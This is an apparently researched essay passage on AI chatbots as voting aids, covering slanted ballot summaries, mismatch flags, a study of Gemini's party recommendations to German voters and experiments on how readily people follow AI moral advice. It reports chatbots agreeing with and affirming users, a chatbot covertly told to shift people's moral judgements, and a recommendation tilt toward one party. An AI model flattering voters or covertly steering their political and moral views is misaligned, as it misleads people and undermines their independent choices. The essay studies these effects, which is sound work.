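Marta's own question can also slant the answer. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested seven newer models with questions that contained a political assumption, and every model's answers shifted towards that assumption. The shifts were generally larger when the models wrote freely than when they chose from a list. So if Marta asks how Measure 12 would protect tenants, she will probably get an answer closer to the first summary, and if she asks how it would discourage builders, one closer to the second. Slants that follow the question would partly cancel out across many voters, but for Marta they are another way a chatbot agrees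 with its user.

It is unclear whether any of this changes votes, because most of the research measures the text and not its effect on readers. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), for example, evaluates how a model changes the framing of a text it summarizes, which could bias a reader. Ash and colleagues' BallotBot experiment can't settle the question, because it compared a chatbot with an official guide, not two summaries with opposite slants.

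Some evidence suggests that unintended slants have little effect. Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found that discussing a policy with a chatbot changed people's attitudes when the chatbot was told to argue for one side, but had no detectable effect otherwise. Shu and colleagues' study of AI-written history suggests that unintended slants do have an effect. Neither study closely resembles Marta's situation, since she is reading about an unfamiliar measure and has to vote on it soon.

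A direct experiment on voters would not be hard to run. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested whether extra context changed the positions of nine models by giving them the official texts of Swiss popular votes in three forms: a short summary, the summary with factual background, and the full text with arguments for and against. Researchers could give voters AI-written versions of the same three texts, vary the slant, and ask how they would vote.

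### Who checks the summary

Official summaries can be slanted too, but critics can read and challenge them before the election. In California, the Attorney General writes a description of up to 75 words for the ballot and a longer summary for the voter guide. The law requires both to be impartial. Johnson (2026) told county election officials in a July memo, *General Election*, that the texts for that November were on public display and that courts could order changes until August 10. The ballot descriptions also list supporters and opponents, the kind of information that halved the effect of wording in Burnett and Kogan's experiment.

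The campaign for Proposition 39, a voter identification measure, used this procedure. Lucas reports that the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had first described the measure as establishing additional identification and citizenship requirements. His final version began "Prohibits citizens from voting unless they present government-issued identification." According to Democracy Docket's *California court shuts down GOP bid to sanitize anti-voting measure*, the campaign argued this was false because people without identification could still submit a ballot, though officials would not count it. In August the Sacramento County Superior Court (2026) denied the campaign's petition, and the campaign appealed. Voters rejected Proposition 39 in November. Nobody can tell whether the wording contributed because, as Burnett points out, we can't run the same election twice.

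California's courts usually defer to the Attorney General on how to describe ballot measures and intervene only in clear cases, though they have sometimes changed a single word. Elmendorf and Spencer describe how a judge replaced "restricts" with "prohibits" in 2012 because the measure banned certain political donations entirely. They also describe how an appeal court replaced "reforms" with "change" in 2010 because "reforms" implied an improvement. But in 2008 a court allowed "eliminates" in the description of a same-sex marriage ban, despite objections from the ban's supporters.

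Courts have an easier time with false statements. In June 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts removed an income tax cut from the ballot because the official summary wrongly stated that it would not lower the tax rate on long-term capital gains, according to GBH (2026), a Boston broadcaster. The state constitution requires a "fair, concise summary", as Bloomberg Government's *Massachusetts Court Tosses Ballot Initiative on Income Taxes* (2026) notes. The remedy was drastic, since an official's mistake kept voters from deciding on the tax cut.

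A chatbot's answer gets much less scrutiny than any of these texts.

| Safeguard | Official summary in California | Chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible author | The Attorney General | A company, but nobody there wrote or approved the answer |
| Duty to be impartial | Set by law | Mostly the company's own policy |
| Public review | Anyone can read it before the election | Usually only the user sees it |
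| Challenge | Critics can ask a court to change it | Critics can complain to the company if they learn of it |
| Opposing views | The guide prints both sides' arguments | Depends on the answer |

Public review matters because individual readers are poor judges of slant. Elmendorf and Spencer had university students rate old ballot descriptions for bias, and the ratings depended on whether the students supported the measure. A measure's opponents have a strong reason to look for omissions in a summary, but they can't examine an answer that a chatbot writes privately for one voter.

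Marta still has some protection that a proxy would not give her. When she marks the ballot herself, she sees the official description and may notice that it differs from the chatbot's. She can also ask several models the same question and look into any differences, as David Rand, who studies misinformation and persuasion at Cornell University, recommended to Marketplace. This works only if the models don't all miss the same thing. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, warned that an answer can seem clear and logical and still miss the part of a race that matters most to a particular voter.

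A company could restore some public review by publishing one fixed summary of each measure and showing it to every user. Both campaigns could then read it weeks before the election and object to its emphasis. But if Marta asked a follow-up question, she would again get an answer that neither campaign had seen.

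## Can a tool tell a citizen that her vote does not match her values?

A tool can tell a citizen that her vote conflicts with answers she gave earlier, but it usually can't determine whether the vote is a mistake. She may have misunderstood the ballot, or she may have a good reason the tool never asked about. Political scientists have tried since the 1990s to measure how often people vote against their values, and the results of the survey method they developed differed from voters' own informed judgement about a quarter of the time.

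Marta got this kind of warning, called a mismatch flag, when she entered a no on Measure 12 after saying that long-time tenants should be able to stay. Flags are attractive as an advisory aid because they appear only when something looks wrong and compare her vote only with values she stated herself, but they may also be the hardest kind of aid to get right.

### Correct voting

A tool needs a standard for a good vote before it can label one a mistake. The best-known standard comes from *Voting Correctly* (Lau and Redlawsk, 1997), which defines a correct vote as the one a person would have cast with full information, given her own values. Someone who wants low taxes and someone who wants generous pensions can therefore vote for opposing candidates and both vote correctly. Lau and Redlawsk argued that citizens do their duty if they vote correctly most of the time, even if they know little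 about politics.

Lau and Redlawsk first measured this in an experiment. Participants followed a mock presidential campaign, voted, and then received complete information about two of the candidates. About two-thirds said they would still vote the same way. This method comes close to asking a voter how she would choose if she were fully informed, but it takes too much time and money to use outside a laboratory.

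Their second method works out each person's correct vote from an ordinary survey. Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk (2008), in *An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections*, applied it to the American National Election Studies, a long-running series of voter surveys:

1. They collected everything a voter might consider: her party, her policy views, the social groups she feels close to, the candidates' personal qualities, and the sitting president's performance.
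2. To find out where the candidates really stood, they averaged the answers of the more politically knowledgeable half of the respondents.
3. They gave more weight to the considerations that seemed to matter to the voter, judging by which questions about the candidates she was willing to answer.
4. They scored each candidate on every consideration from −1 to +1, multiplied by the weights, and combined the results. The candidate with the highest score was the correct choice.

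By this method, an average of 75.1 percent of voters chose correctly in the nine presidential elections from 1972 to 2004. The rate ranged from under 51 percent in 1980 to just over 85 percent in 2004.

Voters were 24 percentage points more likely to vote correctly when the candidates' policies differed greatly than when they didn't differ at all, and the most knowledgeable voters were 20 points more likely to do so than the least knowledgeable. Strong partisans were also much more likely to vote correctly, but partly because the method counts party loyalty as one sign of which vote is correct. People in states with more ballot measures were less likely to vote correctly for president, perhaps because a long ballot divides their attention. Goubin, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Education in Political Information Processing and Correct Voting*, found that more educated people were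 more likely to vote correctly, and expect this inequality to last.

The pattern is similar elsewhere. *Correct Voting Across Thirty-Three Democracies* (2013) covers 69 elections and reports less correct voting where more parties ran or where the system encouraged people to vote for individual candidates, and more where the parties' ideological differences were clearer. The international surveys had fewer questions, so the researchers had to rely on three simple considerations. They suspect that this made voters look better than they were, since most people get the simple things right. The share of "wrong" votes thus depends partly on how many questions the researchers ask.

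A mismatch flag does for one voter, before she votes, what the survey method does for thousands of voters afterwards, so the method's accuracy for individuals matters. When Lau and Redlawsk used both methods on the same participants, the two agreed in just over 74 percent of cases. In the rest, the survey method either classified a vote as wrong when the informed voter stood by it, or classified it as right when she wanted to change it. Even if these errors cancel out in a national average, Marta's own result could still be wrong.

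Few voters seem to think they made a mistake. Bol, Blais and Laslier (2018), in *A mixed-utility theory of vote choice regret*, surveyed Canadians just after their 2015 election. While 39 percent were not perfectly happy with their decision, only 4 percent said it was a bad one. This suggests that many voters would be surprised if a tool flagged their vote. It doesn't refute the much higher American estimates, because people who voted on false beliefs may still hold them after the election.

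### Gemini's advice to 6,022 German voters

The largest test of a chatbot as a matching tool is *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, a paper dated November 2026 by William Atkinson and Paul Saproza, political scientists at LUISS University in Rome. They gave Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, the survey answers of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election and asked it to name the party each of them should have voted for.

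The survey covered three issues: taxes and social services, immigration, and whether to put climate protection or economic growth first. Respondents rated their position on each issue from 1 to 11 and its importance to them from 1 to 5. Atkinson and Saproza uploaded the answers to Gemini in batches of 20 people and told it to return only one party name per person.

They judged the advice by congruence, which is how closely a party's positions match a voter's:

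congruence = −Σ *w*|*x* − *z*|

Here *x* is the voter's position on an issue, *z* is the party's position, and *w* is the issue's importance to the voter. It is the same kind of weighted distance that many voting advice applications use, with a minus sign so that a higher number means a better match. Perfect agreement gives zero. The party positions came from the 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which specialists on each country place its parties on policy scales. The benefit of following Gemini's advice is then

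congruence gained = congruence with the recommended party − congruence with the party she voted for

An invented voter shows how this works.

| Issue | Importance | Voter's position | Party she voted for | Party Gemini recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and services | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Immigration | 5 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Climate and growth | 2 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Congruence | | | −25 | −16 |

She would gain 9 points by following the advice. The recommended party is further from her on taxes, but it is much closer on immigration, which matters most to her.

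Gemini's advice would have raised congruence for just over half of the real voters and lowered it for about 12 percent. For just over a third, Gemini recommended the party they had already voted for. The average gain was 7.84 points, equivalent to moving about a point and a half closer to one's party on an issue of the highest importance.

The gains were largest among the people voting advice applications tend to miss. The predicted gain was 43 percent higher for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32 percent higher for the least educated than for the most educated. This fits the American finding that less educated people vote correctly less often.

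Atkinson and Saproza also compared Gemini with an "expert model", a simple formula that picks the party with the highest congruence for each voter. The two agreed for just under 70 percent of voters. Most of the disagreements stayed within the left or the right, but Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29 percent of voters, compared with about 19 percent for the expert model and just under 15 percent who had actually voted for it. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the expert model matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the pro-business FDP. Gemini recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to under 2 percent of voters, compared with 5 percent for the expert model, and Gemini hardly ever recommended the BSW, a newer party that broke away from Die Linke.

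Nobody has established why. The AfD gets a lot of media coverage, so it may appear more often in Gemini's training text. Gemini may also rate the CDU/CSU as softer on immigration than the experts do, or it may pick parties that take the voter's side most forcefully over those closest to her position. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the parties' shares hardly changed when Atkinson and Saproza reran the whole test. But 15 percent of the individual voters got a different party the second time, so a flag that relied on Gemini could warn a voter one day and approve the same vote the next.

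### How much the German result shows

The gain for half of the voters is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers scored Gemini on the same three issues it had to match people on. The voters chose a party for all kinds of reasons. A formula that considers only those three issues can never do worse than the voter on this score, even if every voter made an excellent choice. So the gain may reflect voters' mistakes or everything else they cared about. Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge that dozens of other considerations could matter and describe the study as a proof of concept.

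BSW voters, for example, were on average among those with the most to gain from Gemini's advice. But the BSW campaigned heavily against sending weapons to Ukraine, and none of the three issues concerned foreign policy. Some BSW voters may have misjudged the party's position on taxes, while others may have cared more about the war.

It is also unclear whether Gemini could see how people had voted. The paper says that Gemini received only their preferences and priorities, but its description of the data prepared for uploading also lists the party each person had voted for. If Gemini could see those votes, it may have matched some of them by copying. It clearly didn't copy most of them, since it nearly doubled the AfD's share.

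Suppose Gemini had used a mismatch flag to warn people whenever they were about to vote for a party other than the one it recommended. It would have warned nearly two-thirds of the voters. In roughly one in five of those cases, switching to the recommended party would have taken the voter further from her own positions, even on the three issues Gemini had information on. Relatively few AfD voters would have seen a warning, but most Die Linke and BSW voters would have.

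Chatbots do much better when the match is obvious. The AI Voting Advice Project's *LLM Voting Advice for Politically Aligned Users* gave 12 models short self-descriptions, such as "I am socially and economically liberal", and asked whether to vote for a Democrat or a Republican. The models refused 51 percent of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash refused 91.7 percent of the time. But all 700 recommendations they made were for the party that fitted the description.

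In some of the descriptions, the voter agreed with a party on the issues but disliked how it pursued its goals. The models refused to answer in about 85 percent of these cases. When they answered, they always named the party she agreed with on the issues. Refusing was probably the better response, since she had told them that she cared about more than the issues.

### Reasons a tool may not know about

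People vote for competence and honesty as well as policy. If Marta agrees with the Builders' Party on most questions but thinks its leader lies, a vote for the Tenants' Party is not a mistake. A better tool could ask about such qualities, and Lau and Redlawsk's method does include them. But it uses the average ratings that knowledgeable respondents give the candidates, on the assumption that nearly everyone values the same qualities. If Marta distrusts a candidate whom most informed people consider honest, the method uses their rating instead of hers.

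Tactical voting poses a different problem, because a simple matching tool would warn many tactical voters that they aren't supporting their favourite party. Lau and colleagues agree that a sensible tactical vote is consistent with a voter's true preferences, but admit that it is hard to distinguish from an incorrect vote in practice. A chatbot could ask the voter whether she is voting tactically, which researchers using a 1980 survey can't do, but it would also need reliable polling to judge whether her tactics make sense.

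Loyalty is more contentious. Suppose Marta's family has always voted for the Tenants' Party, and she votes for it although she now disagrees with most of its programme. Her vote is correct if loyalty is one of her values, but mistaken if loyalty is only a shortcut for guessing which party shares her views, because the shortcut no longer works. *Correct Voting Across Thirty-Three Democracies* counts party loyalty as a consideration but notes that political scientists disagree about whether it belongs in explanations of voting outside the United States.

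Someone also has to choose the questions and their weights. Seven of Marta's answers about housing fit a yes on Measure 12, and three fit a no. If those three concern new housing, and that matters twice as much to her as anything else, yes still wins by seven points to six. If it matters three times as much, no wins by nine to seven. The tool would warn her about voting no in the first case but not the second, and few people could say which weight is right for them.

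Finally, a mismatch may mean that Marta changed her mind. If she answered the question about tenants before she talked with her neighbour, the tool should update her profile rather than question her vote.

### What voting advice assumes about democracy

Most of these problems look like technical ones that more questions and better weights would reduce. Anderson and Fossen (2014) make a more fundamental objection in *What's the Point of Voting Advice Applications?*, arguing that matching voters to parties by policy assumes one disputed view of democracy. On this view, which they call the social choice conception, citizens arrive with preferences and elections add them up, and a competent citizen knows what she wants and finds the party that offers it.

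They contrast this with two other views. Deliberative democrats think politics should change people's preferences through discussion. According to Democratic Audit's *When using Voter Advice Applications citizens should be aware that they reflect...*, deliberative democrats consider preferences a good guide to lawmaking only if people have thought them through. Agonistic democrats see conflict between opponents, including conflict over what an election is about, as a permanent and healthy part of politics.

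A mismatch flag means something different under each view of democracy. If elections add up existing preferences, Marta's no on Measure 12 looks like an error, because it conflicts with what she said she wanted. A deliberative democrat may see her no as a success, because Marta listened to someone who disagreed with her and reconsidered. An agonistic democrat would ask who decided that Measure 12 is about tenants and builders. Marta might vote no because she thinks the city council is using the measure to distract voters from a corruption scandal, and questions about housing would not reveal that.

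Matching still suits the many people who want a party that shares their views and don't know which one it is. But a developer can't claim to be neutral just because the calculation treats every party alike. Anderson and Fossen conclude in *Voting Advice Applications and Political Theory* (2014) that developers should openly defend their ideas about competence, participation and representation or rethink them.

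One way to rethink them is to give users arguments as well as a score. Kamoen and Liebrecht (2026), in *Stimulating deliberative democracy through Voting Advice Applications*, study the effects of adding argument summaries to a voting advice application, including whether users give fewer neutral answers. A flag could similarly show Marta the best case for each vote, without assuming that her earlier answer was right.

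Supporters of flags have a good reply to all these objections, because a flag only prompts the voter to look again. If Marta is voting tactically or has changed her mind, she can dismiss the warning in a few seconds. If she has confused a yes with a no, as happens fairly often on badly worded measures, the warning lets her correct the mistake. Unlike a recommendation, which has to be right about everything that matters to her, a flag only has to be right often enough to be worth a second look. The people who would gain most are probably those with little time for politics.

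### How often a flag would be wrong

Whether a second look is worth it depends on how many warnings are false alarms. Suppose that 30 of 100 votes do not match the voters' values, and that a tool flags 80 percent of those votes but also 20 percent of the 70 that do match. It then gives 24 correct warnings and 14 false ones, so about 37 percent of the people warned had already voted in line with their values.

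In general, if a share *m* of votes is mismatched, and the flag catches a share *c* of those and wrongly marks a share *f* of the others, then

share of flags that are right = *mc* / (*mc* + (1 − *m*)*f*)

Because the formula includes *m*, the same tool is more reliable for some people and contests than for others. The table changes only how many of the 100 votes are mismatched. Its last column assumes that the choice is yes-or-no and that voters switch whenever they get a warning.

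| Mismatched votes | Warnings | Warnings that are right | Mismatched votes if everyone obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 | 8 (31 percent) | 20 |
| 30 | 38 | 24 (63 percent) | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 40 (80 percent) | 20 |

For well-informed voters in a familiar contest, where perhaps 10 votes in 100 are mismatched, obeying every warning would double that number to 20. On a confusing measure where half of the votes are mismatched, it would reduce the number from 50 to 20 in 100. The last column never changes because this tool misjudges a fifth of matched and mismatched votes alike, so a fifth of the votes cast by people who always obey it will be mismatched.

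So the reply that a flag only prompts a second look depends on voters taking that look. The flag does nothing for voters who ignore every warning, and for those who obey every warning it becomes a recommendation that appears only when they disagree with the software. It does the most good if Marta can recognize a false alarm.

These rates are invented. Researchers don't seem to have measured the real ones for any AI voting aid, but Lau and Redlawsk's experiment gives a rough idea. A third of the votes in it were mismatched, and the survey method agreed with the informed voters about 74 percent of the time. If the method was equally accurate for sound and mismatched votes, just under 60 percent of its warnings would have been right. A chatbot that can ask follow-up questions might do better, but one that knows only three issue positions would probably do worse.

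The same experimental design could test a modern tool that flags votes. Researchers would record which votes the tool flags, give the voters full information about the contest, and see which votes they want to change. This would be more informative than checking whether people switch after a warning, since they might switch only because the warning made them doubt themselves.

A developer can reduce false alarms by having the tool warn only when the conflict is strong. If it flagged half of the mismatched votes and 5 percent of the sound ones, 81 percent of its warnings would be right in the original example, but it would miss 15 mismatched votes for every 100 votes instead of 6. This is probably worthwhile on a ballot with thirty contests, because Marta would see five or six warnings instead of eleven or twelve and is more likely to think about each one.

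### What a flag should tell the voter

"Your vote doesn't match your values" is a bad warning. It claims more than the tool has worked out, and it gives Marta nothing to check. A useful warning would name the answer and the part of the measure that seem to conflict, along with anything she said that supports her vote. For example:

> In March you said that long-time tenants should be able to stay in their homes. You are about to vote no on Measure 12, which would limit rent increases for many of them. You also said that you want more housing, and opponents argue that the measure would discourage builders. That could be a good reason to vote no. This tool has no information about whom you trust, whether you are voting tactically, or whether you have changed your mind since March. In tests, about one in three of these warnings was wrong.

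The date lets Marta see that the answer is older than the conversation with her neighbour. The error rate is useful only if the company has measured it with real voters in the same kind of contest. A company that hasn't done so should admit that it doesn't know how often its warnings are wrong.

If the tool's only buttons are "change my vote" and "ignore", Marta has to treat the warning as either right or irrelevant. She should also be able to reply that her earlier answer is out of date, that she has another reason, or that she wants to see the arguments on both sides. Keeping her vote should take no more effort than changing it, and she shouldn't have to explain herself.

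If a tool marks most votes for one party and few for another, its warnings can push people in one direction even if each one is well written and looks reasonable. No single voter can see this pattern, so companies should publish how many warnings they show to supporters of each party, or to each side of a ballot measure, and how often voters who then get full information agree with the warnings. Atkinson and Saproza could detect Gemini's tilt towards the AfD only because they had its advice to thousands of people and a formula to compare it with.

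## Do people take an algorithm's advice on questions of value?

People often follow an AI's advice on moral and personal questions about as readily as they follow a person's, and saying they distrust AI does not seem to make them much less likely to follow it. The effect varies widely between experiments. In one, about a third of participants reversed a moral judgement after reading an AI's arguments, while in another, which involved real money, the advice made no detectable difference. None of these experiments observed real votes, so they can only suggest how voters would treat an advisory aid.

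### Weight of advice

In the standard experiment, a participant answers a question, sees some advice, and then answers again. Suppose researchers ask Marta how many rental flats her city would lose within ten years if Measure 12 passed. She says 400. The software's estimate is 1,200, and she changes her answer to 600. Her weight of advice is the share of the distance that she moved:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer) = (600 − 400) / (1,200 − 400) = 0.25

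A weight of 0 means that a person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it. Earlier research cited in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) found that people usually give other people's advice a weight of about 0.2 to 0.3. An average of 0.25 could mean that everyone moved a quarter of the way towards the advice, or that one person in four adopted it and the rest ignored it.

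Questions of value have no correct answer, but researchers can still measure how much people change their answers if those answers are numbers. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), for example, participants divided a budget among four areas of government, talked to a chatbot and then submitted a final division.

A yes-or-no choice needs a different measure, because Marta can't move a quarter of the way from no to yes. Researchers can argue against each participant's first answer and count how many reverse it. Or they can skip asking for a first answer, recommend yes to a random half of the participants and no to the others, and compare the two groups' choices.

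*ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* describes an experiment from December 2022 that used opposing advice from ChatGPT. The researchers had asked it essentially the same question several times, and it had argued sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one life to save five. Participants' judgements tended to follow whichever advice they got. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, later tested whether people follow ChatGPT's moral advice more readily when it comes with reasons.

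### Aversion and appreciation before chatbots

Older studies have reached different conclusions about whether people want an algorithm's advice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term "algorithm aversion" and noted that people often prefer an inferior human forecaster to a superior algorithm. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), they found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make equivalent mistakes.

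Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that lay people followed advice on estimates and forecasts more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This was true even of forecasts of romantic attraction, where researchers had expected aversion, according to the workshop report *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020). The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among experts. A group of 70 national security professionals relied less on the algorithm than 301 lay people did, which made the professionals' forecasts less accurate.

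According to Tamura and colleagues, Castelo and colleagues reported in 2019 that people are most averse to using algorithms for tasks that seem open to interpretation and depend on intuition. Such tasks would include most moral and political choices.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Dietvorst's result concerns people who have watched an algorithm fail, and Logg's is strongest when the alternative is a stranger's advice. Voters might notice a factual mistake, such as a missing candidate, but otherwise they will seldom see the kind of failure that puts people off algorithms. If Marta follows advice to vote yes on Measure 12 and rents rise anyway, she can't know what would have happened if the measure had lost.

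Measure 12 also combines both types of task. Estimating how many flats the city would lose is forecasting, and Logg's lay people would probably have welcomed an algorithm's help with it. Deciding whether keeping long-time tenants is worth that loss is a value judgement. A recommendation to vote yes depends on both, so Marta may trust the whole recommendation because she trusts the forecast.

Having the final say should protect Marta from bad advice, but it may also make her more willing to accept it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* cites a meta-analysis which found that people prefer systems that have limited agency and only advise. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) notes that letting people modify an algorithm's advice can overcome their aversion to it. An advisory voting aid has both features.

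### How far chatbots move people

Tamura and colleagues asked 130 people in Japan about two trolley problems, thought experiments in which sacrificing one person would save five from a runaway trolley. One involves pulling a switch to divert the trolley, and the other involves pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. Each participant gave a judgement, watched a video of ChatGPT writing arguments for the opposite view, read the arguments aloud, and judged again. About 32 percent reversed their judgement in the switch case and 37 percent in the footbridge case.

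These figures probably exaggerate the AI's influence. The study had no comparison group that heard the arguments from a person or that simply answered twice. An experimenter also reminded each participant of her first answer and then showed her the case against it, which could make some people feel they ought to reconsider. Moving one step on the six-point scale, from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate", counted as a reversal. Tamura and colleagues compare their reversal rates with the usual 20 to 30 percent weight of advice, but weight of advice measures how far people move toward the advice, as a share of the distance from their first answer, rather than the share of people who reverse.

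People also report following AI advice in their own lives. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), most of the 2,302 UK participants discussed a health, career or relationship issue with OpenAI's GPT-4o for twenty minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of this group said they had followed its advice. But so did 59.5 percent of a control group that had only chatted with it about hobbies, so the 16-point gap is more informative than the 75.6 percent figure. Some of the advice was presumably easy to take, and some participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Still, more than 60 percent reported following even high-stakes advice, which is a little worrying.

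The best evidence that advice can fail to change behaviour comes from an experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed this with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

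| Adviser | Average donation |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.80 |
| Another person | £28.30 |
| None | £30.40 |

The differences were not statistically significant. Some participants might have raised their donations while others lowered theirs, which would leave the average unchanged. But what people planned to give before the conversation strongly predicted what they gave afterwards, so large changes were probably uncommon.

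ChatGPT may have had little effect because it adapted to the people it was advising. When the researchers gave it the decision directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In the conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It also affirmed what the participant was doing in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers. Tamura's participants, by contrast, all got arguments against their own view.

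So an aid that tends to agree with Marta may have little effect on her vote, while one that consistently argues for yes could have a large effect. Auditors who ask a chatbot for its view of Measure 12 may also not find out what it would tell someone who has already said she leans towards no.

### Labels, reasons and trust

Knowing that advice comes from an AI does not seem to make people discount it, even on moral questions. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave people advice on everyday conflicts between their own interests and other people's. A language model wrote all of the advice, but the researchers attributed some of it to a human philosopher. Participants rated the human adviser as more trustworthy, but the advice persuaded them equally under either label. Wolff, in a dissertation, also found no meaningful difference between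 AI and human advisers across four studies. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found that ChatGPT's advice worked much like an expert's.

This is hard to reconcile with Castelo's finding about subjective tasks. One explanation is that people object to AI moral advice in general but judge a particular answer by how sensible it sounds. Another is that the algorithms people had in mind in 2019 did not write fluent prose. People now can't always tell a language model's writing from a person's. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), they correctly identified the source of a justification less than 75 percent of the time.

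The reasons given for the advice mattered surprisingly little. In another of Landes's studies, a model gave its recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Good reasons made the advice no more persuasive than no reasons, and absurd ones may have made it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to an answer that seems good enough. That may be too pessimistic, because everyone can think of reasons for picking up litter in a park without an AI's help, while few people could do so for a change to the rules on local tax revenue. However, Krügel and colleagues found the same pattern with a harder moral dilemma, and they suspect that advice gives people an easy way out of such dilemmas.

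People's trust in an adviser is a poor guide to whether they follow its advice. Landes's participants trusted the AI less than the human but followed it just as much. Maier's participants rated ChatGPT as far more trustworthy than the human advisers, but its advice did not affect their donations any differently. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) explains that researchers treat trust, an attitude, separately from reliance, a behaviour.

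Comparing individuals gives a similar result. General trust in AI did not predict who reversed a judgement in Tamura's experiment, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest link. Trust was also unrelated to susceptibility in Ikeda's two studies, which had 1,925 participants in total. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested an AI co-writing tool that makes distant policy risks feel closer. The tool worked both on participants with unfavourable views of AI and on those who liked it, though in the paper's first study neither group's attitudes changed significantly.

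### Whether people notice

People sometimes notice that an AI has influenced them, but they may not notice that it was trying to. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI that used context about the participants changed their decisions, and their average rating of its influence rose from 4.46 to 5.20. Their ratings of its answer quality, intelligence and trustworthiness did not change significantly. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgement and others with a neutral chatbot. They found the two equally likable and convincing, and were unaware that one was trying to persuade them. Their judgements shifted anyway, and the shift was larger two weeks later. The study needs repeating because it had few participants and it is unusual for an effect to grow over time.

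People may find it especially hard to suspect an adviser that agrees with them. The more Maier's participants felt that their adviser agreed with them, the less manipulative they thought it was, whether the adviser was a person or an AI.

A chatbot could also affect how someone votes without mentioning the vote. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules and another that reasoned from consequences. In their first experiment, 124 people discussed twenty moral dilemmas with one of the two. Participants' moral leanings shifted towards their chatbot's approach, and most of the shift remained two weeks later.

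In a second experiment, 274 Americans said how likely they were to vote for eleven proposed local policies, including mandatory vaccination and restrictions on gun ownership. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's preference for rules, which went with less support for all eleven policies. The other chatbot had no such effect. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think in terms of rules would rather leave things as they are than risk doing something wrong. The evidence for the link to voting is weaker than the evidence for the shift in moral leanings, because it comes from a statistical model of how one led to the other. Twenty dilemmas are also far more moral discussion than most people have with a chatbot in one sitting. But if the effect is real, Marta's chatbot could influence her vote on the rent cap months before she asks about it, and a mismatch flag would then compare her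 vote with values that the chatbot had helped to form.

### Which voters would follow the advice

Aversion protects a voter's independence but wastes good advice, while reliance uses good advice but exposes her to bad advice. Suppose Marta would choose the vote that best fits her values in 21 of 30 contests on her own. A sound aid would get 27 right, and a slanted one 15. If she follows the aid in a share *r* of the contests, without being able to tell its good advice from its bad, then on average

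votes that fit her values = (1 − *r*) × 21 + *r* × (votes the aid gets right)

| Share of contests in which she follows the aid | Sound aid | Slanted aid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 21 |
| 30 percent | 22.8 | 19.2 |
| All | 27 | 15 |

A voter who follows the aid more often increases both her gain from its good advice and her risk from its bad advice. To get most of the gain without the risk, she has to follow good advice more often than bad, which requires her to catch the aid's mistakes.

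Uncertain voters are the most likely to follow advice. Tamura's participants reversed their judgement more often if they had found it difficult. On the switch dilemma, they also reversed it more often if they were less confident in it. Ikeda found that advice had more influence on people who particularly fear being wrong. These findings fit the British voting advice experiment, in which the ranking moved mainly undecided voters.

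Age is a less reliable predictor of who follows advice. In Tamura's experiment, people over 65 changed their answers more than students did on the switch dilemma, but only 12 percent of the older group had used a chatbot before, so unfamiliarity may explain the difference. In the larger UK trial, younger people and more experienced chatbot users reported following advice more often.

Distrust may still keep some voters from consulting a chatbot at all. Many of those who do consult one probably find their ballots difficult.

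An aid should have less influence in contests with strong party cues. In a race for governor, most voters know which party they prefer, and the label beside each name reminds them of it. An aid that recommends the other party's candidate has to overcome a confident first answer. On the same ballot, Marta may be choosing between two water board candidates she has never heard of. Because she has no first answer, her thinking starts with the recommendation, and researchers cannot calculate the weight of advice, which depends on the distance between a first answer and the advice.

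A good aid has the most to offer in obscure contests, where a voter's own choice would be close to a guess, but there she has little to check its advice against. Telling her who supports each candidate might help, because naming supporters and opponents roughly halved the effect of ballot wording in Burnett and Kogan's experiment. Researchers don't seem to have compared how voters treat the same aid's advice in prominent and obscure contests, so we don't know how large the difference is.

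## Does confirming a recommendation become rubber-stamping?

Confirming a recommendation often becomes rubber-stamping. In several experiments, people accepted more than half of an automated aid's wrong recommendations, although they were free to reject them. Telling people to check the advice made no difference, but a bonus combined with immediate feedback on their mistakes helped a good deal. None of these experiments used ballots, so we can't tell from them how often Marta would confirm a bad recommendation on Measure 12. They do suggest that she would have trouble catching one.

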